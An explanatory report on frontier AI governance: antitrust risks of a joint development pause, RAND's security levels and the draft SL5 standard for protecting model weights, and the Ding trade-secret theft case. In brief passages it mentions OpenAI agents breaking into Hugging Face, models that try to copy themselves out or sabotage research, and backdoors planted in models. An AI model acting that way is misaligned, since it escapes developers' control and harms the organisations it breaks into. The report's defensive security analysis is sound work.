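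The four subscribers' lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, concerns much less formal conduct. They filed it in California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). That day Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly welcomed it.

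Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, including OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The companies' public agreement that AI should slow down is weak evidence that they promised to slow it by any particular amount. The weeks of joint work could be stronger evidence if the plaintiffs obtain records showing that the companies discussed limits on their models.

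Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

### The two legal tests

Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies must then show that it also benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved those benefits with less harm.

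A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se* (in themselves), including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts do not consider the companies' reasons for making them. If a court put the three developers' contract in this group, the developers could not defend themselves with evidence that the pause had prevented a disaster. Customers could recover three times their losses, and the Justice Department could bring criminal charges.

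The contract looks like a limit on output, even if the three developers will sell as much access to their existing models as anyone wants. Developers compete mainly by making better models, and these three have promised each other not to make them for a while. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) counts limits on developing products as output restrictions.

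### Arguments for weighing the effects

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a college sports association's cap on televised football games, which limited output. It explained that sports teams must agree on some rules or there would be no games to sell. It also recognised that courts may hesitate to condemn a type of arrangement they have little experience with. No court has judged an AI pause, so the developers could ask for the rule of reason too.

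This precedent helps the developers less than it first appears. Frontier models can exist without a pause, because companies already sell them. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Court refused to require a new justification of the per se rule for each industry that is new to antitrust law, so the developers would have to show that their type of agreement is new, not just their technology. The sports association also lost its case, even under the rule of reason.

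A better argument is that the contract sets a safety standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a case about electrical conduit, the Court recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the process for setting them keeps companies from rigging them. Buyers can compare products more easily when they trust a common test. The developers' contract uses an outside laboratory, and each company can resume training as soon as its own model passes.

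However, the Court noted in the same case that companies face closer scrutiny when they jointly enforce a standard than when they only agree on one, and the three developers have added a penalty to theirs. Their standard also stops further work on a product, whereas most standards only affect how companies make one. It is a ban if nobody knows how to pass the test.

### Whether safety counts as a defence

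Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to persuade a court that safety is a benefit the rule counts. The main precedent against them is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results.

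Felstead sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not parties to any sale. The point about third parties may be too generous to the developers, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. The scale of the danger is a more convincing difference, but judges might think Congress should decide how much weight to give it.

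AI developers' best precedent for defending a slowdown on social grounds may be *United States v. Brown University* (1993), in which a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider the social benefits of a financial aid agreement between MIT and the Ivy League universities. But the universities were nonprofits, and the court linked the benefits to students' choice of university. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to relax the Sherman Act for restraints that serve social goals other than competition.

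The developers would therefore do better to argue that testing makes models more reliable and customers more willing to buy them. A plaintiff could answer that publishing each company's test results would achieve the same thing without stopping anyone's research. This answer seems strong on the benefits to customers, but publishing results would do nothing about the race between the companies.

### How the design changes the risk

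Felstead compares four designs from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing when a model shows dangerous capabilities. Voluntary pauses without any commitment are the safest legally, and a contract between developers is the riskiest. A third design, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend. But if those contracts require the other developers to pause when one fails a test, they work much like a joint contract. In the fourth design, a law requires the pause, and companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

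The three developers could reduce their legal risk by dropping the penalty, signing separately with the laboratory and setting an early end date, but each change would also make the pause easier to abandon. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that help rivals trust a pause are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove an agreement. The contract would be dangerous to sign as written. With the changes, the developers could reasonably argue that a court should apply the rule of reason, but it is uncertain whether they would win under it.

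### Easier kinds of cooperation

Most safety cooperation carries much less legal risk than a pause. When a developer warns rivals about a new jailbreak, each remains free to decide what to do, and nobody has promised to sell less. In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of certain cybersecurity threat information between companies from antitrust law. Some AI warnings may fit that exemption, but Congress did not write it with dangerous model behaviour in mind.

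Joint testing is also fairly safe legally. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already released to the public. Felstead suggests fear of legal trouble may explain this limit. The companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep their unreleased models from a rival.

Abbott (2026), the Federal Trade Commission's general counsel from 2018 to 2021, considers common tests, safety standards and incident categories ordinarily good for competition in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. He would withdraw protection from companies that use such work to agree on prices, wages, customers or output, or to exchange sensitive information they do not need. For example, a company could tell competitors about a new hacking technique, but telling them the date of a planned launch might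 not be acceptable.

Companies already do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds safety research and has run an information-sharing arrangement since March 2025. It could host common tests, but moving the three developers' pause into the forum would not make the pause lawful, because the engineers in the 1978 case also acted through an association. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members, so a pause inside the forum would not cover some competitors.

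Some agreements that would help the government could also be legally risky. If three companies agreed to give officials 90 days of pre-release access instead of the 30 in the June 2026 order, so that none would be at a disadvantage for offering more time than the others, they would be jointly delaying their products.

### Whether antitrust fear deters cooperation

The most specific evidence is testimony by Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. He said members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers. They had not discussed how to counter it at all, and he blamed antitrust concerns. Employees of leading developers have also said in private meetings that company lawyers discourage cooperation. In 2014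 the federal agencies found that antitrust concerns had made companies similarly reluctant to share cybersecurity warnings.

Much of this evidence comes from people who want legal protection. The Just Security article is by people who helped develop a proposal for such protection, and it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on common safety measures. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests.

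The evidence shows fairly well that fear of legal liability has stopped some technical conversations between the companies, but not that they would have agreed to a pause without that fear. The *Buist* lawsuit will probably make their lawyers more cautious, even if the plaintiffs lose.

### What the government could do

A company needs protection from lawsuits by federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties. A federal official's promise not to sue protects it only from federal agencies. Informal approval provides even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that officials had known of their price scheme and gone along with it. Encouragement from the White House or state lawmakers would therefore not protect the three developers.

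| Option | Speed | Protection for a joint pause | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Weeks or months | Lower risk of a federal lawsuit | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Advance review | Often months, but faster in an emergency | The Justice Department states whether it intends to sue | States and private plaintiffs can still sue, and the department can change its mind |
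| Wider National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress must act | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | The companies could still lose |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Several months, judging by 2020 | A defence against federal, state and private antitrust claims | The government must start and supervise the agreement |
| New exemption | Congress must act | A defence against antitrust claims | The companies must prove that they qualify |
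| Law requiring a pause | Congress must act | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Lawmakers must choose the limit and the test |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against withdrawing them. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance between February and April 2026, but had issued none on AI security by late July. Guidance could reassure engineers who want to share test methods. It would do little to help companies agree to a pause unless it explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to such an agreement, and even then a court could disagree.

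**Advance review.** The three developers could send their contract to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" stating whether it plans to challenge the agreement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly cleared several joint efforts by medical suppliers. Those efforts were meant to increase supplies, so they were easier to approve than a pause would be. The review would at least make the developers explain their plan to the government before they acted, which would give it some visibility into the companies.

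The **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** applies the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit over it. The law would suit a shared safety laboratory, but it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it does not cover the pause. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending the law to allow temporary, reviewable limits tied to a specific danger. The developers could then present their safety evidence, but *Professional Engineers* would remain a problem unless Congress also told courts to accept that evidence.

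Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the strongest antitrust protection now available, and it would remain in force even if most of the Act expired. An official acting for the president must find that there may be a direct threat to national defence and then invite companies to work out an agreement. The Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably serve the purpose. If the government approves and actively supervises the agreement, companies that follow it have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. An agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed.

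In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The agreement took effect in August, five months after Trump declared a national emergency. Other agreements have covered ships and tankers for the military. All of these helped to supply something, whereas a pause would hold a product back. Critics could therefore object that a pause stretches the Act, as they did when Biden used it to demand reports. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so it fits a pause meant to prevent AI cyberattacks better than one meant to prevent a general loss of control.

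On 23 July 2026, senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies from antitrust liability when they share information, help each other or jointly delay a model to address certain risks, including weapons and a substantial loss of human oversight. Companies planning a delay would have to notify the Justice Department first, but would not need its approval. They would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk.

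Requiring a single motive could cause trouble for the three developers, because a pause would also save each of them a great deal of money on training, and a plaintiff would look for emails that mention the savings. Another useful safeguard in the bill lets a court stop even a sincere pause if it would probably increase the danger, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Congress took 20 months to pass the cybersecurity exemption after the agencies issued their 2014 guidance.

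**A required pause.** A law that limited the pace of AI development would give companies the strongest legal protection and would also bind competitors that refused to sign an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation to limit how fast AI improves itself. Lawmakers would have to answer the measurement questions that the companies have not.

An American exemption would not protect the developers in Europe, which has its own competition law. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

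### Safety as a cover for a cartel

Competition advocates see an obvious danger in letting the largest companies decide together how fast to improve their products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Ferguson, speaking for himself, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), so approval under section 708 looks unlikely for now.

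The suspicion has some history. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the claim. The carmakers allegedly delayed a safety technology, whereas the AI developers would delay capabilities so that safety could catch up, but an outsider might struggle to tell the two apart.

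Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, raises a similar concern about Project Glasswing, the group of more than 40 companies that got early access to Anthropic's Mythos. The partners can secure their products before smaller rivals can, and may learn things that help them commercially. She suggests a Justice Department review rather than a ban. The review could limit what the partners share, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they may use the model for.

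Similar conditions would make the three developers' pause harder to abuse. An independent laboratory could write the test, publish its criteria and offer the test to any developer at the same price. It could collect each company's technical data and tell the others only whether that company's model had passed. The companies would keep competing on price and on the models they already sell. The pause would end on a fixed date unless the government agreed to extend it.

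These safeguards would prevent most hidden deals, but the companies would still save money while customers waited for better models. A fourth developer outside the contract could limit that harm by continuing to improve its own models, but this would also make the pause less useful for safety and soon give the three signatories a reason to end it.

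## Protecting model weights: RAND's five security levels and the draft standard for the highest

A joint slowdown among American developers would achieve little if a foreign government could steal their best model and continue from there. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states. By December 2026 outside assessments reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A group of security specialists has drafted a standard for SL5, but its measures would take years to implement and might need government help.

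### Why weights are hard to protect

A frontier model's weights are a set of computer files, and a thief needs only one complete copy. RAND (2024) put the largest models' weights in the terabytes, and an ordinary portable drive can hold several. The developer cannot lock the files in a safe, because a model works only while its weights are loaded onto chips. The developer needs copies for training, research, internal work and serving customers, and sometimes another organisation runs a copy on its own premises. A thief can look for the least protected copy.

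Weights are still easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and many employees need to know it. Very few people need to read all the weights, because most can work with the model through software without access to the files. Copying terabytes of weights is also slower and more conspicuous than copying a few pages of code.

Models from Meta and Mistral AI had already leaked when RAND wrote its report, and nobody could undo the leaks. RAND considered one or both of the models among the best of their day.

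### Attackers and their methods

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. With their help, it listed 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers had already used most of them against organisations.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
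| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Exploiting weak encryption |
| Getting round the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier |
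| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired |

The experts estimated the chance that a single operation using each method would succeed against an average technology company. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for criminals but feasible for state hackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals may not defend against those eight. The experts disagreed most about what states can do. Many with a national security background said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans from published cases will underestimate the danger.

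### The five levels

RAND divided attackers into five classes and defined a security level to match each one.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
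| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Very limited access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

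The same spy agency can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND's fourth class covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, while the fifth covers the few to which it gives top priority. A developer that builds a more valuable model may therefore need a higher security level even if no attacker has become more skilful.

Attackers are also becoming more skilful. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the industry's safety body, concludes that AI agents can now carry out complex hacking tasks by themselves. If criminals can use such agents to do what once took a government team, the measures listed for SL3 will no longer stop them. RAND defined the levels by the attackers they stop, so the levels still make sense, but its 2024 lists of measures may now be too short.

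A company also cannot make up for a weakness in one area by doing more in another. For example, excellent software security does not stop a cleaner from walking out with a drive that holds the weights.

### How long it would take to copy a model

Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, each stored in one byte (eight bits). The files then take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a fast connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, a thief could copy them in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

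RAND's measures for SL4 therefore include hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Software limits are weaker, because an intruder who controls the computer can switch them off. The time needed to copy the model is the size of its files divided by this rate limit.

The limit must also be high enough to allow useful work. Suppose 10,000 AI agents inside the secure area each write 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and each token takes up 32 bits. Sending out all their text would take 16 million bits a second, and at that rate a thief could copy the model in about 12 days. If the company keeps the agents' intermediate reasoning inside and lets out only a tenth of the text, copying would take 116 days.

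| What has to leave the secure area | Limit, in bits per second | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a million customers at once | 1.6 billion | 2.8 hours |
| Everything 10,000 internal agents write | 16 million | 12 days |
| A tenth of what those agents write | 1.6 million | 116 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would interrupt the company's own work and probably expose the theft. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid detection would need ten times as long, or more than three years in the last case. By then the developer would have replaced the model several times. A thief could save time by taking a smaller, less precise copy. Someone who carried the files out on a drive would avoid the limit, so the building also needs guards and searches.

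RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The table suggests both could be right about different uses. A strict limit suits a model used only inside the company but offers little protection to one that serves millions of customers from a single site.

### The draft standard for SL5

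RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a developer to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

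*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft contains 43 security controls (individual safeguards) in ten families, almost all taken from the US government's main catalogue, with added instructions for AI. It covers only measures that a company must start years in advance, so a full standard would be much longer.

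Under the draft, a company would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building and behind a hardware limit on outgoing data. Each company would set its own limit.

**Buildings.** The secure areas resemble the rooms where American officials read top-secret intelligence. They have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, normally no windows, and entrances with two interlocking doors that let the company check each person. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping. The chip racks need shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. A company can't easily add all this to a finished data centre.

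**Chips.** In most computers, whoever controls the main processor can read what the AI chips are doing. The draft standard requires chips that keep their memory hidden from the rest of the machine, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Designers have to include these features before manufacturing begins. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this protection, but they rely on the main processor for part of it, and Nvidia's security design doesn't cover physical attacks.

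**Staff.** The company would sort its jobs into five levels of sensitivity and vet employees using a form modelled on the government's security clearance form. It would also interview employees at the top two levels. Only those at the highest level could enter a secure area without an escort, and two authorised people would always have to be present.

The drafters admit that some of their requirements may not be enough. For example, the company must screen all outside data for hidden attacks on its models, but no known method reliably catches the work of a sophisticated attacker. The drafters also doubt that private background checks can replace the government's.

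The same defences could help against the company's own models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have had no direct route there from a network with no physical connection to the outside. The draft mentions models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research, but leaves specific measures against them for a later version.

### What the standard would cost in daily work

Under the draft standard, a researcher who studies what happens inside a model could not write and run code interactively in the enclave, because all code there must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature. Today, if she gets an odd result, changing a line of code and rerunning the experiment might take a few minutes. If approval took a day, she might manage five attempts a week instead of dozens, which would slow safety research.

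The draft would partly address this problem by allowing AI agents to write and run experiments on confined computers outside the enclaves, without the full human review. Work that needs direct access to the weights would still have to happen inside them.

The draft would also hinder training across several sites. Computers that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, but the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one delivery a day, but concede that the rule could make training across sites impossible.

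The biggest limitation is that a company could not serve the public from this network, since it has no outside connections. This is much less of a problem for a model used for research inside the company, where it could help to build its successors, and the drafters expect a leading model's value to come increasingly from such work. Once the company put the model on sale, it would need copies on less secure systems, where a thief could steal them. SL5 would therefore mainly protect models that a company has not yet released or never will.

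### How secure developers are now

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, repeats the judgement of Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the defence of internal models, also places the leading developers at about SL3. In an undated talk, *Security*, the task force's leader estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4.

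Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments in the newspaper's report without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about their precision, but the company's own account is not much more reassuring. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it had released in 2025. It described sophisticated insiders, and states that combine previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current defences, and said no frontier developer could stop them. Anthropic is therefore about one level below what its own policy recommends for some dangerous models.

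Anthropic's published safety roadmap lists preventing theft and sabotage among the areas in which it must "quickly and dramatically" become better prepared. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects.

OpenAI and Google had promised less a year earlier. In a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

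Two break-ins support the low assessments. In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*). The hackers used Anthropic's Claude and were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. Access to an employee's account or a running model gives an intruder much less than a copy of the weights would, but a state could use either as a first step towards stealing them.

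### What the government could do

Companies left to themselves are likely to spend too little on security. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a back door in a model and saves it for a war. The back door does the developer no harm in peacetime, so the developer has little reason to spend heavily on finding it. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the *Financial Times* story, warns that stronger security could cost the companies a lot.

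Sharing intelligence would be the easiest kind of help, and the government already does some of it. In September 2026, for example, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory warning developers about large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. *After Mythos*, from IAPS, another think tank, proposes that the NSA also help frontier developers detect threats if the developers volunteer. Nevo would speed up security clearances for key employees so that officials could show them classified warnings.

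The government could also help vet staff, because it has records that private employers cannot search. The nuclear industry provides a precedent for special screening rules. Without new legal powers, a company's monitoring of its employees may conflict with privacy law in states such as California and Illinois.

Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and deception. No commercial tester can imitate a state so closely. But the agencies would have to reveal some of their secret methods so that companies could fix the weaknesses. The agencies would also learn exactly how to break into the companies they tested. A developer in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon might reasonably hesitate to let them test its systems.

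Public money could pay for research on safer chips and for secure sites. Both Nevo and IAPS recommend starting with a small pilot site that runs models. In Nevo's plan, a developer could move a model there in an emergency if it proved unexpectedly dangerous after training. Full-scale data centres, owned by the government and operated with private partners, would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government could also give companies access to equipment normally reserved for itself and its contractors, such as the NSA's strongest network encryption.

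The government could require a minimum level of security as well as offering help. The American state laws and the European code do not require one, and the security guidance NIST is developing for AI is voluntary. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require developers to do more. A later RAND study examined the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where regulators and industry bodies imposed common security standards because they believed the market alone would not produce enough protection.

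If Congress required SL4 tomorrow, every leading developer would probably be in violation. Congress could more realistically require SL3 soon, and SL4 by a fixed date for models that show dangerous abilities in certain tests. All American developers would then bear similar costs. The government would also need inspectors, because under the draft SL5 standard a company's own security chief certifies its buildings.

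### The case that no defence would hold

RAND's experts agreed little about the higher security levels. Some believed that no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. Attackers have broken into American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had strong reasons to protect themselves. A state can also reuse the same tools against many targets, so each additional attack takes few extra resources. Other experts thought that even SL3 might be enough against any attacker.

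The attackers in the Iranian case sabotaged machines in a plant with no internet connection by getting a small program in. Stealing a model from such a site would be harder, because the thief has to get terabytes out. Security can also be useful without being perfect. If it delays a theft by two years, the thief gets an outdated model, and if it forces a state to use its rarest methods, the state can rob fewer companies. These arguments don't apply to sabotage, which needs no large transfer, or to research secrets that an employee can remember.

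Harjas takes the more radical view that, because the developers' security is weak, the United States should not let its companies push the frontier until they can stop state hackers. The lead over China that American companies often say they must protect by moving fast is worth little if China can steal it. In the race model described earlier, a theft that cut the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.05, with enmity still at 0.5, would also lower the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.1.

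This is a strong objection to racing, but waiting for SL5 would take until at least 2028 on the task force's timetable, and Chinese developers could catch up through their own work in the meantime. Racing on has a timing problem too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a special effort, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The sensible first step is to secure the models that help to build other models, since they would be the most valuable to a thief and could do that work without being available to the public. The task force's leader now runs an organisation that is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

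### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Strict security could make it harder for outsiders to learn that a developer is doing something dangerous. RAND's measures for SL4 include putting leak prevention ahead of the organisation's other goals and vetting its investors. The draft SL5 standard adds duties to report foreign contacts and, for the most trusted employees, restrictions that continue after they leave. These rules make sense against spies, but an employee who wants to tell a regulator about a skipped safety test might fear that the company will treat her as a leaker. If fewer people have access, fewer would also notice that the test was skipped.

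Independent evaluators could have similar trouble. Some of their tests require direct access to the weights, and the draft would require evaluators to have an escort and use approved code. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could cite security to keep them out. Foreign evaluators might find it hardest to get access, because the drafters have not decided how to vet people who are not American citizens.

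RAND's experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen. That would make theft harder, but if the company used its best model only internally, those few people and their managers would control an ability that nobody else had. A government-owned site could give officials the same advantage. A president might then find it easier to take over a model than to threaten its developer, the way the Pentagon threatened one in 2026.

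Some of the controls also guard against this danger. The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations, so no one person could copy or move the weights alone. Hardware that runs only approved code also makes it harder for an executive or official to change a model secretly. These protections would work better if one of the two approvers did not answer to the company's management.

A law could also distinguish secrets that need protection from facts that the public or regulators should know. The weights and the details of their defences should stay secret, but a developer can usually disclose that a model failed a safety test without helping anyone steal it. Any law that requires higher security should therefore guarantee access for vetted inspectors and protect employees who report dangers to the authorities.

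## Copied answers, stolen files and leaked know-how

A rival can gain a lot from a frontier developer without taking any model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied designs for the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese start-ups. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. In July 2026 RAND published a study of a third kind of loss, leaks of "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that improve models. More secrecy would reduce some of these losses, but it would also slow research and make developers harder to check.

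### What Ding took and how Google found out

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read the files he later took. The files described Google's custom AI chips, the systems that join thousands of those chips into a supercomputer, and the software that assigns work to the chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied text into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

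In June 2022 a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He later sent Zhisuan's chat group a document that said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

To protect its files, Google logged transfers, limited sensitive files to staff who needed them, and raised an alarm if someone's badge and login were used in different places. Ding hid a trip to China by asking a colleague to scan his badge, so he appeared to be working from his American office.

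Google first caught him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly.

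### What the law could do afterwards

Two federal crimes fit such a case. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

Ding faced seven counts of espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that his lawyer argued the documents were not trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

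The espionage case failed mainly because of timing. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding stole the secrets by uploading them, and he had finished the uploads by the spring of 2023. Their best evidence that he wanted to help the Chinese state came from that autumn, including a presentation that cited Chinese AI policy and an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai. Judge Chhabria called it a "real stretch" for a jury to find that Ding already meant to help the Chinese state when he uploaded the files, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Ding later downloaded the files to his own computer, in December 2023, but prosecutors had not presented that to the jury as a theft.

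After the ruling, a theft can still count as espionage even if no foreign government ordered it. Earlier in the case, Chhabria had rejected the argument that such an order was necessary, Courthouse News reported. But an engineer who steals for a private Chinese start-up and only later looks for state customers may escape the heavier espionage charge, even if the Chinese state ends up with the technology.

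Ding received a prison sentence of a year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. The sentence came 32 months after Google found the uploads, and no court can undo what a rival has learned from stolen files.

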